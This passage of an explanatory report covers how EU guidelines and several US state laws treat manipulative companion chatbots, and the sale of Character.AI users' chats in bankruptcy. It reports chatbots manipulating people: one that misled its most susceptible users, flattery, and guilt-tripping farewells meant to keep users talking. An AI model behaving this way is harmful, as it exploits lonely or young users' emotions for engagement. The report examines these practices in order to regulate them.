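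The ban can apply even if no one intended the manipulation. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback. They exempt incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent likely harm.

Regulators normally ask how a system would affect an average member of the group it reaches. That test would miss a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which misled only its most susceptible users. The guidelines therefore let regulators consider effects on particular individuals when manipulation is highly tailored. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation, but it doesn't list loneliness.

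Companies that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe, but its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The guidelines include the example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice in a scam, though a gang that already ignores fraud law is unlikely to obey a product rule.

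### American laws on companion chatbots

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to respond when users mention suicide or self-harm. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York's governor then signed a second law on 28 October, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

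| Law | In force in December 2026? | Disclosure | Crisis response | Manipulative techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York's first law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Washington's HB 2225 | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for minors |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for minors |
| New York's second law | From 1 January 2027 | Bans posing as human to minors | Bans encouraging self-harm in minors | Yes, for minors |

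California's law also requires companies to block sexual content for minors and remind them to take breaks (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). But it lacks the limits on manipulative engagement found in the Washington and Oregon laws, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). In September 2026, California added a law that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

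Disclosure helps people who might mistake a chatbot for a person, but there is less reason to expect it to protect people who already know they are talking to a machine. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, flattery worked about as well whether or not people knew it came from an AI. If people confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them, reminding them that it is a machine could even encourage them to confide more.

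The Washington and New York laws that take effect in January regulate what chatbots do. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight manipulative techniques that companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from using on minors. They include simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, encouraging secrecy from parents, and presenting purchases as necessary to continue the relationship.

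That list clearly covers a companion that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" It is less clear whether the list covers "I want to say one more thing", which expresses no distress but kept people much longer. The list only gives examples, so a court could decide that this message also prolongs an emotional relationship.

New York's second law is broader. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans twelve features for minors, including flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. It also stops a chatbot from using personal matters that a minor disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The law covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions, and companies can't rely on users' word alone that they are adults. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

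The two states also treat intent differently. Washington's bill restricts excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", and a company could argue that nobody designed the praise because it emerged in training. New York bans outputs that flatter the user, whatever the company intended, so ordinary encouragement could break the law. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by Levy, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

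Both states' bans on techniques protect only minors, although the farewell experiments found effects in adults. Exempting adults is defensible, since some deliberately choose jealous characters and others find the conversations worth the money. But these laws offer an adult who becomes dependent little beyond reminders and a crisis hotline.

### When a company sells the conversations

The company behind a chatbot can keep people's conversations with it and sell them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and then put its business up for auction.

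In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" characters. The sale also included users' profiles and IP addresses, and risk scores for users the company had flagged.

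The company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The attorneys general said the buyer wouldn't have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder.

Character.AI disputes this account. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says the buyer will keep running the service and that chats will transfer so that users keep their characters and histories. It also says that no data from under-18s will transfer and that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards. The winning bid was worth over $32 million, or about $1.50 for each American account, which also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing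 is due on 7 and 8 December.

Whatever this buyer does, such an archive could be useful to a persuader. Users of AI companions may have already written down everything a scam worker spends the first conversations trying to find out, along with their fears and what they are ashamed of. A fraudster could threaten to expose the most private details.

Pausing or calling back would not have protected these users, because they knew they were talking to a real company's product. They would be safer if companies had to delete old conversations, or if any buyer had to keep the promises companies made to users at the time.
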